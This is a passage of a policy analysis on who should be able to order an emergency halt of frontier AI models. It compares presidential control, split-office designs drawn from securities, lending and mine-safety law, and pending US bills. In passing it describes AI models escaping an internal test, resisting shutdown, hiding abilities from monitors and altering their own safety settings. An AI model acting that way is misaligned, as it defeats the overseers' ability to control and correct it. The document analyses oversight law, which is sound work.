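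Planning in Washington has followed this logic. One option discussed in May would have put the National Security Agency (NSA), the national cyber director's office and the director of national intelligence in charge of reviewing models (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*). The executive order Trump signed in June directed the Treasury and the NSA to create classified tests to identify the most capable models, according to The Blaze, a conservative outlet. Developers could then choose to give the government access to a model 30 days before anyone else outside the company.

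The president may still have little technical information. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, puts the annual budget of the Commerce Department's AI testing center at about $10 million, compared with the $2.1 billion the Food and Drug Administration spends overseeing drugs. A president could also cite rivalry with China as a reason to reject almost any halt. Trump has opposed stricter regulation, arguing that it could let China overtake the United States.

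### A government that uses the models

The government also has a defense interest in keeping some models running. A June 5, 2026 memorandum ordered the Pentagon to adopt advanced AI faster while keeping it controllable and within the chain of command, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026). A president who halts a model might therefore be taking it away from troops in the field.

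That loss is real, and whoever decides on a halt should weigh it. But the officials who estimate it are the ones who want to keep the model, and outsiders cannot check a classified estimate. Having one cabinet department use the model and another issue the order doesn't solve this, because both secretaries work for the same president. A regulator whom the president could not dismiss would find it easier to ask the Pentagon for evidence, but would also have trouble rejecting a claim that lives were at stake.

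The government could also use a halt, or the threat of one, to get better terms as a customer. Early in 2026 it wanted unrestricted use of Anthropic's model Claude, including for mass domestic surveillance and weapons that kill without human input. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then ended the partnership and labeled the company a supply-chain risk, according to the newspaper editorial *The ‘secretary of war’ and a tech CEO*. A few months later the same administration forced two of Anthropic's models offline. Even if the two decisions were unrelated, other developers may reasonably wonder what would happen to them if they refused the Pentagon.

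An order might also exempt the government itself. This can be justified, for instance if government security teams need a model to find the weaknesses that attackers would exploit, but it would leave the president with a tool that nobody else had. Rozenshtein (2025) argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that human limitations constrained earlier expansions of presidential power, and that AI removes those limitations.

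Supporters of presidential control can fairly reply that a heavy user like the Pentagon has strong reasons to want a safe model. Soldiers suffer if a model deceives them or breaks down, and the Pentagon might notice a fault before any regulator did. The argument is most convincing for faults that would hurt the user, and less convincing for a model that works well for the Pentagon but could also help a terrorist make a biological weapon.

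### What a mandate covers

Kagan wrote that agency experts have "neither democratic warrant nor special competence" to make the value judgments behind most policies. Deciding how many hospitals may lose a service to reduce a small risk of mass deaths is such a judgment, and supporters of elected leaders conclude that someone the public chose should make it.

A president's claim to a mandate is often weaker than it sounds. Kagan herself noted that an election rarely shows what voters think of the winner's particular policies, and she put more weight on the president's need for future public support. The public seems fairly cautious about AI. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) cites a September poll in which half of American adults said that development should pause. Trump said in the same month that a strong president was all the control AI needed.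 He cannot run for another term, so voters can punish him only indirectly. In November they gave the Democrats both houses of Congress. Trump had already promised to become "Mr. Veto" if that happened, according to *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026).

Voters do not elect cabinet secretaries. The president chooses them, the Senate seldom rejects them, and many voters could not name the Secretary of Commerce. A secretary's democratic authority comes from the president's power to dismiss them at any time. If a secretary wrongly leaves a dangerous model running, voters can blame the president for choosing that secretary or for failing to step in. They could not fairly blame the president in the same way for the decision of a commissioner the president could not dismiss.

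Some accountability still gets lost. A president can let a secretary make an unpopular decision, wait for the public's reaction and then claim the credit or dismiss the secretary. Involving more officials makes it easier to shift blame. The AI Kill Switch Act would give a role to the Secretary of Homeland Security, the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and each could blame the others if a halt went wrong, much as New York's governor and council did. A public, written order from the president would largely prevent both problems. Kagan argued that when Congress gives a power to a cabinet secretary, courts should usually let the president direct its use, so on her reading the president could issue such an order even if the law named only the secretary.

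### Secret orders

Hamilton praised a single executive for being able to act in secret and for being easy to hold responsible. In an AI emergency, that secrecy could prevent people from holding the executive responsible.

If a president publicly halts a model but keeps the reasons secret, voters can see who acted and how the halt hurt them, but not whether the danger was real. The secret reason might be a dangerous vulnerability or a grudge against the company. If the order is also secret, as it could be for internal use or an unreleased model, voters don't know there is a decision to judge. The same is true if experts recommend a halt and the president secretly refuses, and voters might learn of the refusal only after the disaster the experts had feared.

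The present system operates with a good deal of secrecy. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) found in October that the administration had still not published its framework for reviewing frontier models, so outsiders did not know which models it covered. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says that Trump took control of releases "in near-total secrecy" and without explicit authority from Congress. Kagan's defense of presidential power gives little support to such a system, because she found that presidents are freer to serve narrow interests when the public cannot see their involvement.

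Some secrecy is unavoidable, since a detailed explanation of why a model is dangerous could teach others how to misuse it. The government could still publish the order, its legal basis and the name of the official who signed it, and release the evidence later. In the meantime it could brief Congress privately, much as the New Republic article proposed sending Congress redacted reports. But members of Congress, rather than voters, would then be checking the president, and an insulated regulator could give them the same briefing.

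## The case for splitting the power between offices

People who distrust both a president acting in secret and a commissioner whom no voter can remove can argue that no single office should control a halt from start to finish. Congress has already divided several emergency powers this way, including those over stock exchanges, emergency loans and dangerous workplaces. The arrangements differ most in what happens when the offices disagree, which probably matters more than how many offices take part.

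### Closing the stock exchanges

Section 12(k) of the Securities Exchange Act gives three emergency powers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the expert body that regulates American stock markets. The president has a different role in each.

The SEC can stop trading in one company's shares for up to ten business days without involving the president. It can close every exchange in the country for up to 90 days, but only after the president replies that he "does not disapprove". In a market emergency, such as a sudden collapse in prices, it can immediately impose almost any other restriction on trading on its own authority. Such an emergency order lasts ten business days, or up to 30 calendar days if the SEC finds that the emergency continues, unless the president ends it sooner.

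The exchanges stay open if the president never replies, even though "does not disapprove" sounds weaker than "approves". An older version of the law did require approval. In *Delegation of Authority to Approve Suspension of Securities Trading* (1982), the Department of Justice suggested that Congress had made this check explicit because the SEC was otherwise fairly free of presidential supervision. The department also concluded that the president could delegate the decision to the Treasury Secretary, so an unelected official might exercise the check in practice.

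Judges have only a small role at first. They cannot suspend an SEC order during review unless a panel holds a hearing and finds the order arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. They must also judge the order on the information the SEC had at the time, so a closure isn't unlawful just because it later looks unnecessary.

It isn't obvious which of the three powers an AI law should copy. A halt order usually names one company, much like an order suspending trading in one company's shares, which the SEC can issue alone. But turning off a model that hospitals and banks rely on might disrupt the economy about as much as closing the exchanges. A legislator could base the choice on how many people depend on the model, for example by letting the regulator act alone against an unreleased model but requiring the president's agreement for one in wide use.

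Time limits also need protection against evasion. The SEC once suspended trading in a company's shares for more than a year by issuing one ten-day order after another. In *SEC v. Sloan* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that the law did not allow successive orders based on the same facts.

### Emergency loans

Congress gave a second office a say in the Federal Reserve's emergency lending after an unpopular decision. In 2008 the Fed's board could authorize loans to failing firms without anyone else's consent, and it rescued the insurer AIG, among others. In 2010 Congress required the Treasury Secretary's approval and limited the loans to programs open to many borrowers, as the St. Louis Fed's *The Fed's Emergency Lending Powers Explained* describes.

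Under section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, at least five of the seven Federal Reserve Board members must normally vote for emergency lending, and the Treasury Secretary must approve the program before it starts. The board then has seven days to give two congressional committees its justification, the borrowers' names and the terms, and it must update the committees every 30 days.

Congress worried that the Federal Reserve would act too freely, and requiring a second approval was a sensible response. That model fits AI less well, because many people worry more that nobody will act at all. The ban on helping a single firm would not carry over, because a halt order will nearly always target one developer. An AI law would therefore have to rely more on the second office to prevent favoritism or revenge.

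### Mines and factories

The Department of Labor enforces two safety laws that divide the power to stop work very differently. Under the mine-safety provisions of the U.S. Code, an inspector who finds an imminent danger must order everyone out of the affected area, apart from a few exempt people. The order stands until an inspector finds that the danger has gone. The mine's operator can appeal to a separate review commission, but neither the commission nor a court can grant temporary relief. Conditions that are not yet an imminent danger but may become one go through a slower procedure, with an investigation and, if anyone affected asks, a public hearing.

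A factory inspector who sees an equally serious danger can only warn the workers and the employer and recommend that the Secretary of Labor go to court. OSHA's *Procedures to Counteract Imminent Dangers*, the section of the law that covers this, limits a judge's order made without notice to the employer to five days. Anthropic's draft AI bill would also require the government to persuade a court. Under the workplace law, workers can sue a Secretary who arbitrarily refuses to act, and the judge can exempt people needed to remove the danger or keep machinery ready to restart. An AI order could similarly let safety researchers keep access to the model.

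The two laws seem to differ more because of politics than principle. Congress passed a coal-mine safety law in 1969, after an explosion in West Virginia killed 78 people. A year later the Senate voted to let the Secretary of Labor close a plant in imminent danger, but dropped the provision in negotiations with the House. *The Job Safety Law of 1970*, from the Department of Labor, calls this the only significant point on which the Senate yielded.

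Giving one inspector so much power leads to some debatable orders. In a case that reached a federal appeals court (Fourth Circuit, 1974), an inspector had ordered a withdrawal because of debris in a passageway and two loose roof bolts, which the company argued were not an imminent danger. A mine inspector has to limit the order to the area where the danger exists, so a mistake may close only one passage. But an official who wrongly halts a frontier model could interrupt work across the country, unless the order covers only some users or abilities.

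### What a second office does to the errors

In *Human fallibility and economic organization* (1985), the economists Sah and Stiglitz pointed out that organizations differ in how they "aggregate" their members' errors. They had business projects in mind, but the arithmetic applies equally to halt orders.

Suppose two offices review every warning about a frontier model. Each misses a real danger 30% of the time and raises a false alarm over a safe model 10% of the time. Their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one office makes a mistake by the other no more likely. (All these numbers are invented.)

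Suppose two offices judge each model independently, and each misses 30% of dangerous models and wrongly halts 10% of safe ones. If either office may order a halt, a dangerous model keeps running only when both miss the danger, which happens 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). But a safe model keeps running only when both offices clear it, which happens 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so false alarms rise from 10% to 19%.

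If both offices must agree, they halt a dangerous model only when both recognize the danger, which happens 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time. Misses therefore rise to 51%, while false alarms fall to 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%.

At these rates, if 100 of 1,000 warnings were real, one office acting alone would miss 30 dangers and halt 90 safe models. Letting either office act would reduce the missed dangers to 9 but increase the needless halts to 171. That is worthwhile if a missed danger costs more than about four times as much as a needless halt. If only 10 of the 1,000 warnings were real, a missed danger would have to cost more than about 42 times as much. The disaster in the earlier cost example was 500 times as expensive as the halt, which would favor letting either office act in both cases.

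Real offices won't be fully independent, though. They may read the same test results, from the same company, and hire people with the same training. Suppose that in half of all cases the second office just repeats the first one's conclusion. The results then move halfway back towards those of a single office:

| Who can halt | Missed dangers, independent errors | False alarms, independent errors | Missed dangers, half the decisions copied | False alarms, half the decisions copied |
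|---|---|---|---|---|
| One office alone | 30% | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Either of two offices | 9% | 19% | 19.5% | 14.5% |
| Both must agree | 51% | 1% | 40.5% | 5.5% |

A second office adds nothing if it always copies the first. To judge independently, each office would need its own funding and testers, and the developer would have to let both examine the model. Two cabinet secretaries might still make the same mistake because they answer to the same president. A president paired with a regulator insulated from presidential control would probably do better, but only while that insulation lasted. A president who can dismiss the regulator's commissioners at will may end up controlling both decisions.

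A second office can also make the first one careless. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards may make nuclear facilities less secure, partly because people relax when they expect someone else to catch a problem. If each office in the example relaxed until it missed 55% of real dangers, both would miss the danger about 30% of the time. Letting either office order a halt would then be no safer than relying on one careful office.

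### Ackerman's rising majorities

A split can also change over time. Bruce Ackerman, a Yale law professor, worked out such a scheme in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), after the September 11 attacks. He wanted the government to be able to detain large numbers of suspects soon after an attack, without that power becoming permanent.

Under his scheme, the president could act alone for a week or two while Congress debated. A simple majority in Congress could then approve the emergency for about two months. Another two months would need 60% of the vote, the two after that 70%, and every later extension 80%, so a minority could eventually end the emergency by voting no. Opposition parties would have special access to information about how the government was using its powers.

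The case for requiring a larger majority at each renewal is that ordinary renewals can become a habit. After the Paris attacks of 2015, France declared a 12-day state of emergency and kept renewing it until 2017, according to a Temple University article on permanent emergencies. The New Republic's *Congress Needs to Rein in Presidential Emergency Powers Now* describes bipartisan proposals in the US Congress that would end a president's emergency after 30 days unless Congress voted to extend it. France's experience suggests that such votes may not be enough. Even Ackerman's thresholds might not have helped much at first, since the French National Assembly approved the first extension by 551 to 6.

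Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, doubted the scheme would work, noting that "hundreds of days is not a short time". They also expected officials to use the emergency label too readily once it existed. If terrorists killed a dozen people in a shopping mall, few politicians would want to tell the families it wasn't an emergency. After several false alarms, the public might see each new declaration as an empty exercise. Tribe and Gudridge thought the country might instead need "narrow but constant power", such as patient improvements in how agencies process information.

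That last criticism suggests that this part of Ackerman's scheme would suit AI better than terrorism, since a halt order can be narrow and a regulator can test models all year. Other parts fit AI badly. He would allow an emergency only after an attack, whereas the main purpose of halting a model is to act before the disaster. His rising majorities also make most sense if the danger, or at least the panic, fades with time, but a model that can help someone build a biological weapon can still do so months later. At the 80% stage, 21 of the 100 senators could end a halt that everyone else wanted to keep. A long halt would probably be better handled as an ordinary licensing decision, with a full hearing and published standards, than under emergency law.

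### Starting, continuing and lifting a halt

Under most of these designs, legislators must also decide how long a halt can last, and it seems best to make halts easy to start but difficult to extend. Either office might issue a provisional order, which is a short halt based on preliminary evidence before a full finding or hearing. Extending the halt could then require approval from both offices or from a court. ARI's 72-hour order and the two-month limit in the 2024 model bill both follow this pattern. In the example with independent errors, the offices would still halt 19% of the safe models they reviewed, but for most of those models the halt would last days rather than months.

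It is hard to know in advance how long the first order should last. After September 11, a House committee backed the *Emergency Securities Response Act* (2001), which would have extended the SEC's emergency orders from ten business days to 30, and in some circumstances to 90 calendar days. Congress later settled on the present limit of 30 calendar days. For AI, the first order should last at least as long as it takes to run the tests that might clear the model. Otherwise the offices will have to decide whether to extend it with no better evidence than they started with.

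Who can lift a halt gets less attention than who can start one, but it can undo the benefit of splitting the power. Suppose either office can start a halt and either can lift one. Once the second office has had time to object, the halt continues only if both support it. If neither office changes its mind, misses rise from 9% back to 51%. If both must agree to lift the halt, misses stay at 9%, but false alarms also stay at 19%.

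The SEC and mine-safety laws have nearly opposite rules for ending an emergency order. The president can end an SEC emergency order without finding that the emergency is over or giving any reason. A mine inspector can lift a withdrawal order only after finding that the danger has gone, and the miners' representative can challenge that decision. The mine rule protects better against lifting an order too early, but it sets no deadline, and an inspector who fears blame may put off declaring a mine safe.

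A workable rule for AI might separate the two reasons for lifting a halt. The experts would decide whether the danger had passed. The president could lift the halt despite the danger, for instance to restore a hospital service, but would have to sign a statement accepting the risk. People exposed to that risk could have a right to challenge the decision, as miners do. The president could still override the experts, but the public would know that it had happened.

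### Delay, blurred blame and deadlock

Delay is the most obvious objection to splitting the power. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), a later paper by Sah and Stiglitz, lists the time needed to reach agreement as a familiar drawback of committees. If a model is helping attackers break into power stations, an hour spent looking for a second official could allow serious damage.

Existing laws partly address the problem of delay. Another section of the U.S. Code lets as few as two Federal Reserve board members approve emergency lending when fewer than five are available, provided all the available members agree. The SEC must consult the Treasury and the Federal Reserve before closing the exchanges, unless the emergency makes that impracticable. Officials can also prepare the paperwork in advance. In May 1940, as German armies advanced through France, the SEC (1940) drew up an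 order to close every exchange until the end of the month, with a line for President Roosevelt's approval. None of this helps if the second official wants more time to think, and only letting one office act first would fully solve the problem of delay.

Hamilton complained that New York's governor and council could each blame the other, and his complaint applies to any split of power. Uranium mining shows how serious the problem can get. According to the Department of Labor's history, the Atomic Energy Commission found dangerously high radiation in the mines in 1947. Several federal agencies had limited authority over the mines, but none was clearly responsible, and there was very little enforcement. By 1967 almost a hundred miners had died of lung cancer, and officials expected up to a thousand more deaths.

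Written orders would help show who used the power and why. A mine inspector, for example, has to sign each withdrawal order and describe the danger in detail. It is harder to identify who prevented an order. Section 13(3) requires the Federal Reserve to report the loans it makes, but it doesn't require a report when the Treasury Secretary refuses to approve one. The president likewise doesn't have to explain a refusal to let the SEC close the exchanges. This gap would be dangerous for AI, because after a disaster the public would want to know about any halt that was refused. An office that refuses a halt should have to sign its refusal too, even if the government keeps the reasons secret for a while.

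Deadlock has also held up safety decisions. In 1966 the Labor Department and the health department could not agree on which should run a national job-safety program. Neither would compromise, according to the Department of Labor's *Tragedy in the Uranium Mines*, so their joint task force had nothing to recommend to the White House. The next year, the Federal Radiation Council, made up of representatives from several agencies, split over how much radiation to allow in uranium mines. The Labor Department wanted a stricter standard than the Atomic Energy Commission did.

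That deadlock lasted a day. On May 5, 1967, Labor Secretary Willard Wirtz adopted the stricter standard alone, without public hearings, under an older law on government contracts. He had held back until then because he thought uranium mining wasn't really his department's business. He could break the deadlock only because the contracts law gave him a power that didn't depend on the council. An AI law could plan for deadlock by stating what happens if the offices disagree. For the first few days, the safer default is probably to keep the model off. After that, the halt does more harm the longer it lasts, and the office that wants to continue it should have to persuade someone else.

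## Where current laws and bills place the power

Each of the two main bills in Congress would let one cabinet secretary order a halt. The secretary would have to consult others but could overrule them.

Three Republicans and three Democrats are sponsoring the FRONTIER Act, which reached the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows it went first to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, announced the AI Kill Switch Act the same day, a few days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

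The texts introduced in July compare as follows:

| | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Who must be consulted | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Secretary of Commerce and Director of National Intelligence |
| Trigger | An imminent catastrophic risk | A "covered incident" that has already happened |
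| What an order can stop | Training, release and internal use | Running the model and access to it; training is not listed |
| How long it lasts | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | No limit |
| When a court can review it | After a final order, except for constitutional claims | On a petition filed within 60 days |
| Largest civil penalty | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million per day |
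| Largest prison term | 10 years, for willful violations | None |

### The secretary and the experts

The FRONTIER Act would create an expert office and let the Secretary of Commerce overrule it. The Under Secretary for AI Security would write the safety rules, receive incident reports and license private evaluators to examine the largest developers, and could also demand a new assessment of any of those developers at any time. But the Secretary would appoint this official, and the bill expressly makes a halt order valid without the official's agreement.

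If the Secretary ordered a halt that the Under Secretary considered pointless, the written record might at least show the disagreement. Before making a full finding of danger, the Secretary has to apply any relevant testing methods the department has published and attach the results, which the developer and several congressional committees would see. But a Secretary who wanted more discretion could avoid this duty by not publishing any methods.

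The AI Kill Switch Act would have the Secretary of Homeland Security act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the department's cyber-defense arm. Some technical staff would then be close to the decision, but most of them are experts in defending computer networks rather than in testing AI models.

Neither bill gives anyone removal protection, so a president who disagreed with either secretary about a halt could dismiss them.

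The FRONTIER Act also requires little disclosure when the Secretary decides not to order a halt. The Secretary must tell Congress about each order within three days and report twice a year on orders issued, renewed, rescinded or lapsed, but that report need not cover evaluators' warnings that the Secretary decided not to act on. State attorneys general could sign up to receive evaluators' referrals and so might learn of a warning, but they couldn't order a halt themselves.

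### Which dangers count

Under the FRONTIER Act, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving someone help, not publicly available, with a biological, chemical, nuclear, radiological or cyber weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

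This definition leaves out a good deal. If a model used in a thousand hospitals recommended slightly wrong drug doses and 200 patients died over a year, the Secretary could not use section 8, because there would be no single incident and probably none of the three kinds of conduct. The definition also excludes the federal government's lawful activity, so danger from the Pentagon's own lawful use of a model would not justify a halt.

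The word "imminent" may restrict the Secretary less than it appears to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". A literal reader could conclude that the risk must exist now but the disaster itself could be years away. On that reading, a model that could help someone build a biological weapon over the next three years would qualify today. A court might well require more urgency, but if it didn't, the emergency power would come close to a general power to suspend dangerous models.

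The AI Kill Switch Act requires less harm but more delay. A covered incident can be any of four events:

- a model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it hides an ability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown system;
- it does something its developer or operator didn't intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

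Three of these require no injury. An AI agent changing its own safety settings to finish a task faster might be enough, although the order would have to be proportionate to what had happened. The Secretary can act only after one of the four has occurred, so a test result suggesting that a disaster is likely next week would not be enough.

The bill also excludes anything that happens during "structured testing". This may rule out the July escape of OpenAI's agents from an internal test, the incident that gave the bill much of its publicity. The government could argue that the test ended when the agents left the controlled environment, while the company could argue that everything they did was part of it. The bill's text is dated July 13, so the drafters probably hadn't considered this case. The incident also prompted a proposed change to the FRONTIER Act. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam,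 one of its sponsors, wanted to add language on containing models and was pushing for a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

### How far an order reaches

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act applies to anyone who has trained or started training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, regardless of revenue. The Secretary can order a complete halt or restrict only certain users, purposes or means of access. The Secretary can also make an order conditional on safeguards, for instance by letting a developer keep running a model internally as long as it stays in a sealed environment.

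Unless the Secretary chooses otherwise, an order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, a common way to pass one model's abilities to another. A company therefore couldn't escape the order by retraining the model slightly and renaming it. The order would also bind other firms that knowingly help the developer carry on, such as a cloud company hosting the model, but not someone who had already downloaded the weights and was acting independently.

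The Kill Switch Act covers fewer companies. It applies to models whose training would cost more than $100 million at market prices for computing power, but only if the company offers such technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A start-up that trained a very capable first model and kept it for its own use would not be covered. The bill's list of things the Secretary can stop doesn't mention training. The list is introduced with "may include", which leaves a little room to argue that the Secretary could stop training too, but the shutdown capability that companies must maintain concerns finished models.

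The bill's main advantage is that companies would need to have the ability to stop a model, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts in place before any emergency. When writing the detailed requirements, the Secretary would have to consider milder measures, including slowing a model down or moving dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version. This addresses the earlier example in which customers fail to keep a backup because they don't expect a halt. The bill would also have the government check that a company had obeyed, by inspecting its premises if necessary. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act has no comparable provisions for preparation or inspection.

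Neither bill's fines look large for a leading developer. A company earning $20 billion a year takes in about $55 million a day, more than five times the FRONTIER Act's daily maximum for a single violation. The threat of prison would probably matter more, as would the bill's instruction to judges to order compliance without the usual proof of irreparable harm.

### Forty-five days without a judge

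The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. Normally the Secretary must first give the developer notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard. The Secretary can skip all of these steps if the danger is too close to allow them, but must explain why in writing.

The developer then has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. A provisional order ends after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that comes first. Requesting a hearing early can therefore shorten the order. If the developer applies on the first day, the Secretary must decide by day 31, and the provisional order can last only until day 38. Waiting until day ten could delay the decision until day 40, and the order could then last the full 45 days.

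To keep the model off for longer, the Secretary must issue a final order while the provisional one is still in force. That requires a written finding of danger, and either a decision on the hearing or the end of the ten days without a request for one. If the Secretary fails to decide, no final order can follow and the model comes back on. The Kill Switch Act has the opposite default. A company can ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider within 48 hours, and the Secretary has five days to answer, but silence counts as a refusal and the order stays in place.

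The FRONTIER Act's hearing is more favorable to the developer than the usual procedure in one respect, because the Secretary must hand over all the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it. But the Secretary, or an officer the Secretary picks, also judges whether the evidence is adequate. No court can suspend the halt until there is a final order, although a developer can still argue that the law itself is unconstitutional.

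After that, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within ten days. The judge can overturn a final order only if it is unlawful or "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion". In practice, the judge asks whether the Secretary looked at the relevant evidence and reasoned sensibly from it, and might have to uphold the halt even if they would have left the model running.

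Final orders last up to 90 days, so a model could be off for 135 days before the Secretary had to make a second full finding. The Secretary can renew an order as often as the facts justify, with no overall limit, though the Office of Rep. Trahan stresses that each renewal needs a fresh finding. Nobody outside the department has to agree to any renewal, although a court can review each one. The bill also forbids repeated provisional orders on substantially the same facts, the tactic the Supreme Court ended in *Sloan*.

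The developer can also apply at any time to have an order lifted, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. Every order has to state the conditions for lifting it, which should make it harder to keep changing the demands. The bill does much less to prevent a Secretary from ending a halt too soon. A Secretary under pressure could let an order lapse while the experts still thought the model dangerous. Congress would have to be told of the lapse and the basis for it within seven days, but the bill doesn't require the Secretary to publish that explanation or get the Under Secretary's agreement.

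The public might know less than Congress. The Secretary must publish final orders, with sensitive details removed, but does not have to publish provisional ones. Customers whose model stopped working might wait six weeks for an official reason. The Kill Switch Act handles this better by requiring the company to tell users, as far as practicable, that there is an order and how it may affect them.

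A company has 60 days to challenge a Kill Switch order in the federal appeals court in Washington. The bill has no procedure for ending an order that was justified when the Secretary issued it. If engineers fix the model four months later, the Secretary can presumably lift the order, but the bill sets no deadline or test that would require it, and the periods for reconsideration and court review will already have closed.

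### The clause that binds the president

The most unusual part of the FRONTIER Act is its exclusivity clause, which would make Section 8 the only means by which any federal official, "including the President", could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could ask a court to block such a restriction if it were imposed any other way. The clause would rule out much of the justification the government relied on when it used export-control law in June.

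The clause would not rule out every presidential restriction, because it covers only actions based wholly or substantially on catastrophic risk. It would not apply if a president restricted a model to keep a foreign rival from using it and catastrophic risk played little part in the decision. A president who was acting on catastrophic risk might also describe the order as a measure against a foreign rival, and the developer would then have to prove the real reason, perhaps from classified documents.

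The clause might also cover informal pressure. It applies to "any action" with the purpose or effect of limiting a model, and a request to delay a release can have that effect. A court could rule that the developer was free to ignore the request, but that ruling would be of limited use to a company that complied because it feared losing government contracts.

The two bills would also conflict in some cases. If a rogue model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Homeland Security would be using the Kill Switch Act to take an action that the FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause reserves to the Secretary of Commerce. The FRONTIER Act allows other laws to authorize such an action if they expressly refer to section 8, but the Kill Switch Act doesn't. Congress could fix this by adding a sentence with that reference before passing both bills.

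Giving only the Secretary of Commerce the power to order a halt makes the Secretary easier to hold responsible for the order. It also means that if the Secretary misses a danger, no other federal office could order a halt on the same grounds.

### Anthropic's draft

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The bill would require the Commerce Department to petition a federal court before it could stop a model, and to make its own detailed case, separate from an outside evaluator's findings. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider the harm that the order would do to the developer, users and the public.

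Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft would require the judge to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it on. In the cost rule's terms, the draft includes *C* but omits *p* × *L*. The omission may matter less than it seems to, because the government's petition would be all about the danger and a judge could hardly ignore it. Still, the company's lawyers could cite the explicit instruction to consider the harm of blocking the model.

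Requiring a judge's agreement means two offices must approve a halt, which in the earlier arithmetic made false alarms rarer but missed dangers more common. The best argument for the design is that a judge would be more independent of the Commerce Department than another cabinet secretary would be. But the judge would also know much less about AI than either the department or the company, and a judge who did not defer would have to choose between their experts.

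The warnings might also be worse under Anthropic's draft, which lets evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organization, expected these evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. Under the FRONTIER Act, evaluators need a license and can lose it if models they approved turn out to be unsafe, unless they had flagged the problem. Anthropic's draft also gives the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or to define a safe model, so tightening the rules would take another act of Congress.

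It improves on the FRONTIER Act in places. Hashim credited it with good provisions on company security and with addressing containment failures and the risks of automated AI research. The case for a judge is also easy to understand from Anthropic's position, after the government had forced two of its models offline. Zvi Mowshowitz was less kind, writing that the company seemed more worried about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about whether the government could enforce them against everyone.

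After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the part overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He suggested that future policy proposals would address some of the other complaints. As drafted, that part would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk, which the FRONTIER Act would not do.

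### The SAFE AI outline and the states

On November 19, 2026, Reps. Sara Jacobs (D), Don Beyer (D) and Celeste Maloy (R) released an outline of a third House bill, the SAFE AI Act. In the announcement, Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), they promise "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", but they don't name the official who would hold it. If the bill keeps the word "immediate", its trigger would be stricter than the literal reading of the FRONTIER Act. The sponsors are still asking for comments on the text.

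The clearest difference so far is in how the proposals treat state law. Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", meaning states could add stronger protections. The FRONTIER Act would override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks. It doesn't list emergency halts among the subjects it would override, and its exclusivity clause binds only federal officials, so a state might still be able to give itself the power to halt a model. A developer would probably challenge such a law in court.

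No state has gone that far. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier-AI laws, but *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes them as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California came closer in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

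California law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. State officials could therefore learn of an emergency within a day but have no AI-specific power to stop the model. The federal Kill Switch Act would give the Secretary that power, but companies would have 15 days to report even the most urgent incident.

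### Europe and China

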